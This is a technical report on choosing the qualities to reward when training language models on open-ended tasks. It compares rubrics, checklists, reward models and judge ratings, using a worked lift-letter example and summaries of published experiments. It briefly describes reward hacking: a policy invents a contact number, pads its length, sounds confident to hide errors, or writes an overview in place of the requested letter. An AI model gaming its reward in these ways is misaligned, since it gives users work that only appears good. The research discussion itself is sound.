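# Choosing Which Qualities to Reward in Open-Ended Language Model Tasks

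## Open-ended tasks, rewards and the terms used here

The first stage of building a language model, pretraining, trains it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and an update to the model makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more common.

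When a task has one right answer, a program can compute the reward by comparing the response with that answer. When the task is to write a letter or explain an illness, there is no single right answer, so someone has to decide beforehand which qualities make one response better than another. These might be accuracy, completeness, brevity, tone, safety or some mixture. The training procedure runs the same way whether they choose well or badly.

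### Tasks with and without an exact answer

The product 17 × 24 is 408, and a few lines of code can check a model's final answer against it. Programming tasks can often be checked too, even when they have many correct solutions. There are many ways to write a function that sorts a list, but a developer can test each one by running it on known inputs and checking the outputs. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when an objective comparison with a definitive ground truth can determine whether an answer is correct, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity.

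Subjectivity is only part of the difficulty. Advice on a sore knee and an explanation of inflation for a twelve-year-old both contain plenty of facts that a model can get wrong, but these tasks have no single text or figure that every good response must match. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a response can differ greatly from a reference answer (a response that developers take as good and use for comparison) without being any worse. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes open-ended responses as meeting some aspects of a request and missing others, which a pass or fail cannot record.

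An open-ended task has many acceptable responses and no exact answer to compare them with. Tasks are often only partly open-ended. For example, a program can count the words in a letter but cannot check whether the letter is courteous. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semi-verifiable" for medical, legal and financial questions, where correctness and taste both matter a great deal.

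### How a reward changes a model

Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F by turning a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. Through trial and error, the choices that lead to reward become more frequent, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. The rule that picks the action is called the policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. This reward doesn't measure fuel use, so two policies that keep the room in that range equally often score the same, even if one burns more fuel.

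With a language model, the model itself is the policy, and an action is usually a whole response. One round of training goes like this:

1. The training program takes a prompt from a collection.
2. The policy writes several responses to it, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. The scoring procedure gives each response one number.
4. An update changes the model's internal parameters so that the better-scoring responses become more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely.
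5. The changed policy goes on to new prompts.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, scored them. They updated the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that compares each response's reward with the average for its group.

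The reward is usually a single number for the entire response. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same push up or down. If a letter scores well because of its second sentence, the update makes the fourth sentence more likely too, and the difference between them becomes clear only over many samples.

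Reinforcement learning also differs from the older method of training on example answers, in which developers train the model to reproduce text like a good letter, word by word. A reward only ranks what the policy has already written. Reinforcement learning therefore suits tasks with many acceptable responses, because nobody has to pick one as the target. The policy also learns what "better" means almost entirely from the scores. Most training recipes penalize the policy for moving too far from the model that training started with, because the score is at best a stand-in for quality and optimizing hard for it can go wrong.

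### Where the score comes from

Developers get the score from three main sources, which they often combine. The simplest is an exact check, in which a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the tests. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert dates the term to his group's work on Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, in the autumn of 2024, and credits the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model with making the method famous. Wolfe argues that exact checks are harder for a policy to exploit than a learned score, but they only work for tasks with a clear answer.

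A reward model applies to more tasks. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a separate model to predict these picks. That model can then score any response, including ones that no person has read. This is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the recipe in 2022, with comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and a further 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Nobody has to write down what makes a response good, because the annotators' picks reflect it, but the picks don't separate one quality from another. Wolfe counts this as a loss of control, since a developer who wants slightly shorter responses with the same accuracy has no obvious way to ask for that.

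The remaining source is a judge, a language model that reads the prompt and the response and returns an assessment. Without further guidance, it gives a holistic score, which is one overall rating with no separate verdicts on listed points. Gunjal and colleagues used a judge like this as a baseline, rescaling its ratings from 1 to 10 to between 0 and 1. They also ran a version in which the judge saw a reference answer. Alternatively, developers can give the judge a list of things to look for.

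All of these sources reward particular qualities, but they differ in who chose them. For an exact check, whoever wrote the test chose them. For a reward model, the annotators chose them gradually, perhaps without a shared view. A judge that gives only a rating rewards whatever its training has led it to favour. With a written list, whoever writes it chooses the qualities and writes them down before training begins.

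### Rubrics, criteria and dimensions

Such a list is called a rubric. The word comes from education, where it means a scoring guide for student work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models, where it means a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. The paper sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement. An analytic rubric gives a separate score to each aspect, such as clarity or completeness. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no statements and is also called a checklist. Many of the rubrics that developers use as rewards are atomic.

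Lambert reprints a ten-item rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some items are nearly mechanical, such as the requirement that the response contain exactly five artifacts. Others require considerable judgment, such as the requirement that the language stimulate curiosity. Both kinds are criteria, meaning statements about a response that a judge can mark true or false, or score.

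This report distinguishes criteria from dimensions. A dimension is one respect in which a response can be better or worse, such as accuracy or brevity. A criterion stands for all or part of a dimension, and may do so badly. For example, a letter with 190 words of padding meets the criterion "under 200 words" but is not brief in any sense a reader would care about.

Plesner and colleagues note that "verifier", "grader" and "judge" are all names for the model that assesses the criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) makes a more useful distinction between the evaluator, which scores each criterion, and the aggregation, which is the rule for combining those scores. A training run can fail because the scores are wrong or because the aggregation combines sound scores badly.

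### The lift letter

For example, a housing manager asks a language model for a letter telling tenants that the lift will be closed for two weeks. The model's developers have written a rubric of five checks, each with a weight, a number that sets how much the check counts in the total.

| Check | The letter ... | Weight | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | states the dates | 3 | completeness |
| B | says what help there is for people who cannot use the stairs | 3 | completeness |
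| C | gives a contact | 2 | completeness |
| D | is courteous | 1 | tone |
| E | is under 200 words | 1 | brevity |

The entries in the dimension column are debatable. For example, someone could classify B under safety, or under fairness to disabled tenants, and might then want to give it a different weight.

To turn the verdicts into a reward, Gunjal and colleagues use a weighted average. Write w for the weight of a criterion and v for the verdict on it, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. For a rubric with k criteria the reward r is

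r = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Suppose the policy writes a letter that gives the dates and explains that a porter will carry shopping upstairs and help anyone who needs it. The letter names nobody to call, its tone is brusque, and it is 260 words long, so it meets only A and B. Its reward is (3 + 3) / (3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 6/10 = 0.6. Adding a sentence with the manager's telephone number would raise the reward to 0.8, while making the tone courteous instead would raise it only to 0.7, because a contact has twice the weight of a courteous tone.

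Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weights. If all the weights are positive, the reward lies between 0 and 1. If they are also equal, the reward is the share of criteria that the response meets, as in *RubricArmor* (2026). Some rubrics also list faults, which have negative weights. For these rubrics, Plesner and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues divide by the sum of the positive weights alone, so a response with every merit and no fault scores 1 and a sufficiently bad one scores below 0. If the developers replaced check E with the fault "runs to 200 words or more", with a weight of −1, the same letter would score (3 + 3 − 1)/9, or about 0.56.

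An exact check is the same formula applied to a rubric with a single criterion, such as "the final answer is 408". The weight is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the reward is the verdict, 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues formally describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as rubric-based training with one criterion, whose verdict comes from a match with the known answer. The equivalence covers only the arithmetic. A program that compares two numbers is almost never wrong, but a judge deciding whether a letter is courteous may well be, and the formula does not correct for that. A rubric can mix the two kinds of verdict, and in the lift letter a program could decide criterion E by counting.

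Plesner and colleagues argue that even in the one-criterion case of a sum, a known answer makes the outcome easy to verify but leaves open what to reward and by how much, since a developer might also care about the style or length of the working. For the letter, the developers plainly make this choice when they set the five checks and their weights, which define what the policy will become good at doing, or at least good at appearing to do. A letter with an invented telephone number could pass C if the judge has no way to check the number. Researchers call this sort of gain reward hacking, meaning a rise in the reward without an improvement in what the reward was meant to stand for. Omissions matter too, because if the developers drop B, a letter that offers nothing to a wheelchair user on the fifth floor can score a full 1.0.

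## Why a single overall score is often not enough

The developers in the lift letter example could skip the rubric, ask people or a judge which of two letters is better overall, and train the policy on the answers. The first choice in designing a reward for an open-ended task is whether to leave quality implicit in this way or to state its dimensions.

The brusque, 260-word letter from the earlier example scores 0.8 once a contact is added. A second letter meets every check except B and scores 0.7, but an annotator prefers it. She may value courtesy highly, want a short letter, or not have noticed that the second letter offers nothing to people who cannot use the stairs. Her pick looks the same in all three cases. If the courteous letters in a reward model's training data also tend to be short, the model may learn to reward brevity instead of courtesy, and a policy trained on it could write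 curt two-line notices.

### What people reward when they give one score

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) investigated what goes into an overall score. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A different group marked the same responses for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or stating something false. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusal lowered it most, while factual errors and misreporting of material in the request lowered it by much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were too rare (under 1% of responses) to provide much evidence about whether people mind them.

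Hosking and colleagues also tested the effect of a confident tone. They used hidden instructions to make the models write either assertively or hesitantly, and checked a subset of the responses for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive responses. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. As the researchers acknowledge, this could mean that better responses tend to be more assertive, but together with the missed errors it suggests that a policy could raise its score just by sounding sure. The models in the study are old, but the people rating them missed the errors, so better models would not necessarily solve the problem.

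More recent work found that people tended to rate longer responses higher. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. They compared responses to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen. Of the twelve text features they measured, length had the largest association with ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. Relevance to the prompt came next at 3.69 points, and lists and headings were associated with an increase of 1.93. Phrases expressing caution, which they used as a measure of safety, had almost no association with ratings.

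The median response was only 57 words long, so many of the longer ones probably contained more useful information. The stand-ins were also crude; for example, the researchers measured factual content by counting numbers and capitalized words. Adding all twelve features raised the explained share of the variation in ratings only from 19.5% to 25.6%. Still, a reward model can easily pick up on length, and a policy can increase it without adding information.

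Other datasets show different preferences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined data in which preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap too small to separate them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that people favoured politeness in PRISM but apparently not in votes from arenas, where users compare responses from two models. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), annotators in two well-known datasets, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, often preferred the response that validated the user, while those in a third, Community Alignment, often preferred the other response. People therefore do not consistently prefer long, flattering answers. Each dataset mixes the dimensions differently, and a developer cannot identify the mixture from the overall picks alone.

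### Training on a rubric instead of a rating

If stating the dimensions helps, a policy trained with a rubric should do better than one trained on the same judge's overall ratings. Gunjal and colleagues tested this with the training set-up described earlier, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians wrote grading rubrics. They kept 1,000 conversations for testing and took 3,500 training prompts from the rest.

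| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate, with no reward | 20.4% |
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating by a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

In the three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one rating from 1 to 10, without scoring each dimension separately. The table therefore shows the effect of giving the judge a written list of dimensions.

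The best rubric beats the plain overall rating by 12 points, but not all of that gain comes from decomposition, because the model that wrote the rubric had a reference answer and the judge giving the plain rating did not. Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric adds 7.8 points, and using a rubric written without a reference adds 8.1. If the two effects added up, using both would give 39.8%, but the actual score is 35.9%. The rubric and the reference seem to give the judge some of the same information about what a good answer to the particular question contains. On these numbers, a rubric adds about 8 points for a developer who has no reference answers and about 4 for one who does.

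Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric variant as significantly better than the rating with a reference, but the scores in the table, 32.0% and 31.7%, are too close to support that claim.

Most of the benefit of a rubric seems to come from making the judge's model spell out what to look for before it rates anything, rather than from having a more knowledgeable model write the rubric. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics itself, without reference answers, the policy scored 32.7%, compared with 23.9% when the same model gave plain ratings. The training sets may have differed slightly in size, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of almost nine points.

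HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it grades responses by rubric. A policy that has learned to cover the items on a medical checklist will score higher there whether or not a patient would find the answer better. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a less circular test because the score is the share of correct answers. After training on about 20,000 science prompts, the rubric-trained policy beat the one trained on plain ratings by up to a relative 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. If the plain-rating policy got 35% of the questions right, for example, a 7% relative gain would be about 2.5 percentage points. This is modest, but it suggests that the policy learned something besides how to satisfy checklists. The result is not evidence about tone or completeness, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

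The choice of criteria also matters, since a generic set used for every prompt did worse than criteria written for each question.

### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares training on checklists with training on a reward model built from human preferences, which many developers would otherwise use. Gunjal and colleagues did not make this comparison. The method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), starts with 130,000 instructions from real conversations. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes a checklist for each instruction and scores two responses on every item from 0 to 100. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether a keyword is present, the program's result also counts. The response with the higher weighted average of item scores is treated as the better one. Direct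 preference optimization (DPO) then makes the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, more likely to write the better response in each pair and less likely to write the worse one. This model had already been through post-training.

The researchers repeated the training with four other ways of choosing the better response. Two used the reward models Skywork and ArmoRM, which give each response an overall score. The "UltraFeedback" version had the 72-billion-parameter judge rate the same four qualities for every prompt (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) and averaged the ratings, so it also combined separate scores. The "plain judge" version had the same model give an overall score without a checklist.

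| Source of the preference | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Plain judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist (RLCF) | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

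IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well responses meet explicit requirements in the prompt. The FollowBench column gives the average share of requirements met. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are more general, and use a language model to choose between the response and one from another model.

The last two rows give the most informative comparison for decomposition, because the same large model was the judge in both. The policy fell below its starting point on all five benchmarks when trained with overall scores but improved on all five with checklists, which no other method in the table did. The checklist version also used programs, but they explain only part of the gain. On a stricter FollowBench measure, which counts a response only if it meets every requirement, the starting model scored 71.4, RLCF without programs 73.8 and full RLCF 75.3.

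The paper's title is harder to defend on AlpacaEval, where Skywork scored 44.8 and RLCF 36.2. Length explains part of this gap. Adjusting for it roughly halves the difference, but Skywork is still clearly ahead, at 41.5 to RLCF's 37.1. ArmoRM and UltraFeedback also beat RLCF on the adjusted score, and Skywork was slightly ahead of RLCF on Arena-Hard.

This pattern is roughly what we would expect if each kind of reward does best on tests that resemble it. Checklists lead on benchmarks that count how many requirements a response meets, and a strong reward model leads on benchmarks that compare the overall quality of responses. This is only a tendency, since both reward models also improved InFoBench scores by several points. The benchmark results can't show which kind of test is closer to what users want, so a developer choosing between checklists and a reward model would have to decide that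 separately.

### What an overall score can capture

Any list of checks leaves something out. A letter could pass all five lift checks and still sound patronizing to the tenants who need help on the stairs. A reader would probably notice this at once, even if they hadn't thought to list it. Psychologists have long found that people have limited insight into what drives their judgments and tend to give plausible reasons afterwards.

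PRISM offers a partial test of this, because participants said which of seven qualities mattered to them before they rated any responses. Those who put more weight on a quality did not, on average, reward the text feature that Chen and colleagues had designed to represent it. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. So people's stated priorities were informative, but the researchers lost that information when they reduced qualities such as "creative" or "safe" to features a program could count. A judge that reads for meaning should do better than a word count, though the criterion it is given can also fail to capture the intended quality.

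Stating the dimensions does not guarantee more accurate judging either. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared language model judges with human raters who used the same kind of rubric. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put all the responses in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. On how well responses followed instructions, the tau between GPT-4o's overall scores and the humans' was 0.536. When both answered a list of yes-or-no questions instead, it was 0.464 if GPT-4o answered the questions one at a time and only 0.167 if it answered them all at once, when it tended to say yes to everything. Agreement may have been lower partly because the researchers scored each response by its share of yes answers, which gave trivial and essential requirements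 equal weight.

Their results on student essays were mixed. On one essay task, GPT-4o's scores agreed with human scores better for four of five traits than for overall quality. On the other two tasks, agreement was at first higher for overall quality than for any single trait. After the researchers added examples and context to the trait rubrics, agreement on some traits became higher than agreement on overall quality. They suggest that scoring traits separately helped on the first task because its overall rubric was so complicated.

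In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) found a larger difference in the same direction. They measured agreement between model and human scores with a version of kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best model reached about 0.60 on a dataset with overall scores, but only 0.41 on one with three traits and 0.32 on one with six. The datasets contain different essays by different students, so the drop could have other causes. On the six-trait dataset, agreement was 0.57 for cohesion but only 0.20 for grammar, where the model marked about a point lower than the humans on a five-point scale. A consistent error like that is fairly easy to correct once someone has measured grammar separately.

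How much these studies count against rubrics depends on whether human scores are the right target. In the essay dataset with overall scores, the human scores correlated with length at 0.71 and the model's at 0.47. Longer student essays may well be better, but a judge could also agree with people because it shares their bias toward length. For the human trait scores in the other two datasets, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.18. This fits the idea that narrower questions reduce the effect of length on scores, although the essays again differ. RLCF also gives some reason to question human judgments as the target. Its checklist scores were worse than Skywork's at predicting which response people prefer on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, yet training on them produced a better policy on the three benchmarks with explicit requirements.

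Human ratings of separate dimensions may not be independent. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some responses written for a different prompt. The annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though a mismatch with the prompt does not make a statement false. Their bad overall impression had apparently affected their ratings of separate qualities. Asking annotators to rate accuracy makes them consider it, but their ratings may still partly reflect how much they like the response.

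### When to use which

An overall score makes most sense when readers recognize quality quickly but struggle to describe it, as with humour or the voice of a short story. It works better when developers have many comparisons from people similar to the eventual users, and when those people can see everything that matters in the response. If the aim is for users to prefer the model's responses in side-by-side comparisons, Skywork's AlpacaEval result is a good reason to keep a reward model.

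Stating the dimensions is more useful when a prompt makes several explicit demands, or when an appealing response can hide a serious mistake. It also helps when developers have no reference answers, which is where the rubric helped most on HealthBench. Developers need to know the task well enough to write a sensible list of dimensions, and they need a judge that can apply it.

The lift letter calls for both written criteria and overall judgment. An annotator who lives on the ground floor might never notice that a letter doesn't mention the stairs, so the developers have good reason to write B down. Courtesy is harder to break into parts, so for D, asking the judge to rate the overall tone may work just as well.

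## Where candidate dimensions come from

A developer who decides to write the dimensions down can write one list for all prompts or a separate list for each. A single list takes little work to write, and people can read and debate all of it. Separate lists can cover what a particular request needs. But a training run may use tens of thousands of prompts, so a language model usually writes the separate lists, and their quality depends a lot on the information that model is given.

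### One list for every prompt

Early systems used a single list of rules or principles. In 2022 DeepMind trained Sparrow, a dialogue model, partly on a set of short rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be a person. People talked to the model, tried to make it break a particular rule and recorded whether it had. Later that year Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a language model instead of people to judge harm. Given a written principle and two responses, the model picked the response that fit the principle better.

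Both lists mainly describe behaviour that developers want to avoid in any conversation. A rule against threats applies to a letter about a lift as much as to medical advice, so it belongs on a general list. General rules for what a good response should contain are harder to write. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, which introduced RLCF, objects that methods of this kind assume a fixed set of criteria can be comprehensive.

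Gunjal and colleagues tested a fixed list of four equally weighted criteria. The response had to be free of factual errors, answer all essential parts of the question, be concise, and meet the user's practical needs. These criteria did worse than question-specific ones. They attribute the difference to requirements and common mistakes that a generic list misses.

The lift letter shows how this could happen. The generic list includes completeness, but the judge still has to decide whether the "essential parts" include help for people who cannot use the stairs, much as it would when giving an overall rating. If the judge doesn't think of this, a letter without such help gets full marks. Four short criteria are also a fairly weak version of the generic approach, and a longer list might have done better.

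Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller difference in a later paper, *ARES*. They used a language model to turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric of about 11 criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no post-training, on these questions with four rewards. One reward used a fixed rubric of broad criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.

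| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 44.43 | 38.84 | 34.20 | 49.53 |
| Fixed rubric | 45.97 | 39.19 | 45.66 | 51.79 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.13 | 37.12 | 10.54 | 46.25 |
| Rubric for each question | 41.45 | 38.24 | 54.88 | 52.69 |

WritingBench tests writing, and the four benchmarks missing from the table test knowledge, mathematics and programming. The question-specific rubrics have the best average, but only because of IFEval, where each prompt sets its own exact constraints on things like length or keywords. Without IFEval, the fixed rubric would have the higher average, 52.8 to 52.3.

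On HealthBench, the question-specific rubrics came last, behind even the overall rating. Li and colleagues suggest that generic qualities are enough for some broad tests, but the way they made the rubrics may also have contributed. In one of their medical examples, a response earns 10 points for identifying the herpes simplex virus and loses 10 for omitting a distinction between the amino acids arginine and lysine. A model that writes criteria from a document may overweight whatever the document discusses, and a policy trained on many such rubrics could learn to supply details that patients don't need.

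Writing criteria for each prompt doesn't guarantee a better reward. It helps most when requirements differ a lot between prompts, and it can hurt when the criteria are poorly chosen. For the lift letter, a developer could reasonably take courtesy from a general list, but would need to look at the task to find check B, help for people who cannot use the stairs.

### Adding general criteria to specific ones

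A developer can also combine criteria specific to each instruction with criteria shared by all of them. RLCF generates a checklist for each instruction and adds the same "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. To meet it, a response must address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a tone that suits the context.

The researchers added it because, in their initial experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. For the lift letter, the overview might read: "The letter should politely tell tenants that the lift will be closed from 3 to 17 March, that a porter will help anyone who cannot use the stairs, and that they can call the manager on the number below." With a phone number underneath, this could pass all five checks, but the manager couldn't send it to tenants. Someone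 writing criteria for a letter is unlikely to think of requiring that the response be a letter. Training exposed this gap, and a general criterion can close it for every prompt. According to the RLCF paper, an earlier team had a similar problem and added three hand-picked instructions to its reward model.

The universal requirement combines directness and tone in one question, although the researchers wanted each checklist item to test a single aspect of quality. A developer can't tell from a low score whether the response was padded or had the wrong tone.

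Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine a rubric score, a constraint score and an overall score. Before training, one model writes a weighted rubric for each prompt. Another model looks for explicit constraints in the prompt, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, and writes small programs to check them. During training, a judge gives each rubric criterion 1 if the response meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The judge also gives the response an overall score out of 10 without using the rubric, and the programs check the constraints.

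Write s_r for the weighted average of the rubric verdicts, s_c for the share of programs that the response passes, and s_g for the overall score divided by 10. The reward R is

R = (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α)

where α sets how much the overall score counts. If the prompt has no constraints that a program can check, s_c drops out and the denominator becomes 1 + α.

Suppose the housing manager's request had included the 200-word limit. A program would then check the length, and the rubric would contain only checks A to D. The brusque, 260-word letter from the first example meets A and B, so s_r is 6/9, or about 0.67. It exceeds the length limit, so s_c is 0. If the judge gives it 5 out of 10 overall and α is 1, the reward is (0.67 + 0 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.39. Cutting the letter to under 200 words without changing anything else would raise the reward to about 0.72. The same cut would add only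 0.1 under the original rubric. Because a program checks it, the length limit now controls a third of the reward instead of a tenth. A developer might want this for a strict limit but probably not for a mild preference.

Weng and colleagues combine separate criteria, an overall score and programs because each has different strengths. Separate criteria show whether a response meets particular requirements, but can miss how its parts work together. An overall score can reflect coherence and trade-offs, but it is hard to interpret and unreliable for strict constraints. Programs check those constraints reliably but can't assess much else.

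Weng and colleagues tested the combined reward on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a judge identifies better responses. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 66.3 when it judged responses on its own and 78.1 with the combined reward. The gain was largest on prompts with precise instructions, where the score rose from 34.4 to 53.8. A stronger judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, improved less, from 80.0 to 85.1. Training with the combined reward also raised the average scores of four policies on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. Those gains are relative to the models before training, so they don't show that the combined reward is better than a rubric alone. However, Weng and colleagues report from separate tests that its three parts complement one another.

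### Experts and reference answers

The most direct way to get criteria for a particular prompt is to ask someone who knows the subject. HealthBench uses criteria written by physicians, who gave more weight to the clinically important ones. Gunjal and colleagues report a total of about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. The benchmark groups them along five axes, which are dimensions in the sense used here: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. The physicians' criteria specify what each axis means for each patient, so completeness might require a question about medication in one conversation and a warning to call an ambulance in another.

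Physicians are likely to know which omissions could harm a patient, even when a response reads well. But their time is expensive, and Li and colleagues identify reliance on expert-written rubrics as one of the main obstacles to using rubrics at scale. Shen, Qiu and colleagues describe expert rubrics as often precise but sometimes limited in coverage (*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, 2026). In the HealthBench training experiment described earlier, human-written rubrics did about as well as those a model wrote from reference answers.

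Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model a question and its reference answer and asked it to write 7 to 20 criteria. The model had to label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake. It also had to make each one self-contained, so that someone without expert knowledge could apply it. The instructions described the reference answer as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive.

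One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer uses a formula to show that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, then recommends starting with about 150 for safety. The rubric makes both the formula and this starting dose essential. A judge with no medical training could check for these, which is the main attraction of the method. But the rubric also makes the reference author's judgment a requirement, so a response recommending a different starting dose would fail an essential criterion even if that dose were equally defensible.

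A reference answer can also contain too little to build a rubric from. Another question is about the solubility of boric acid in ethanol and benzene, and its reference answer says only, in one sentence, that the acid is more soluble in ethanol. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria comes from that sentence. The model must have taken the rest from the question or from its own knowledge. The question also contains the word "immulcifiers", presumably a mistake for "emulsifiers", and the rubric requires the response to explain how immulcifiers affect solubility. Training on this rubric would reward a policy for accepting the mistake.

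### The prompt alone

Developers who have neither experts nor reference answers can ask a model to write criteria from the prompt. This takes little effort and works for any prompt. The RLCF paper tests this method and warns that the checklist may just repeat the instruction. For "write a friendly letter about the lift", the model might write checks for whether the text is a letter, is friendly and is about the lift. Most responses would pass all three, so the checks would give the policy little to learn from.

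Weng and colleagues try to avoid this by giving the rubric writer more guidance. A small model first sorts the prompt into a broad type of task, and GPT-5 then writes the rubric using instructions for that type. Under these instructions, the criteria should overlap little and still distinguish between responses that are all broadly acceptable.

The evidence on rubrics written from the prompt alone is mixed. As the previous section described, they produced much better policies than plain ratings on HealthBench. Shen and colleagues got much worse results, described below. A model that hasn't seen any responses also has to predict what mistakes the policy will make, and may do so badly. Gunjal and colleagues used reference answers to generate their rubrics, but removing the pitfalls from those rubrics still left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. They suggest that the model had trouble predicting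 the most common or serious failures, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

### The failures in sample responses

The model can read some responses before writing the criteria. In RLCF, four versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer the instruction, so the responses vary in quality. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads them and writes a checklist of all the ways a response could fail, giving each item a weight from 0 to 100.

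The researchers compared these checklists with ones that the same large model wrote from the instruction alone. They rated checklists for 50 instructions themselves, and GPT-4o rated checklists for 500. In the table below, naturalness means the criteria follow from the instruction, objectiveness means a judge can check them without relying on opinion, comprehensiveness means they cover most of what matters, and atomicity means each one tests a single thing.

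| Rater and type of checklist | Naturalness | Objectiveness | Comprehensiveness | Atomicity | Preferred overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers: prompt alone | 94.9 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 |
| Researchers: with responses | 93.9 | 91.9 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o: prompt alone | 88.0 | 88.9 | 69.2 | 98.6 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o: with responses | 85.1 | 89.7 | 64.8 | 99.0 | 51.2 |

Both sets of ratings favour the response-based checklists overall, but they differ on which qualities improved. The researchers' ratings show a large improvement in atomicity, while GPT-4o's show almost none. Comprehensiveness rose in one set and fell in the other, although the paper describes the trends as consistent. The researchers rated only a small sample from the easier part of the benchmark, so their ratings don't settle the matter. The uncertainty about comprehensiveness is a problem because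 the main reason to look at responses is to find criteria that the writer would otherwise miss.

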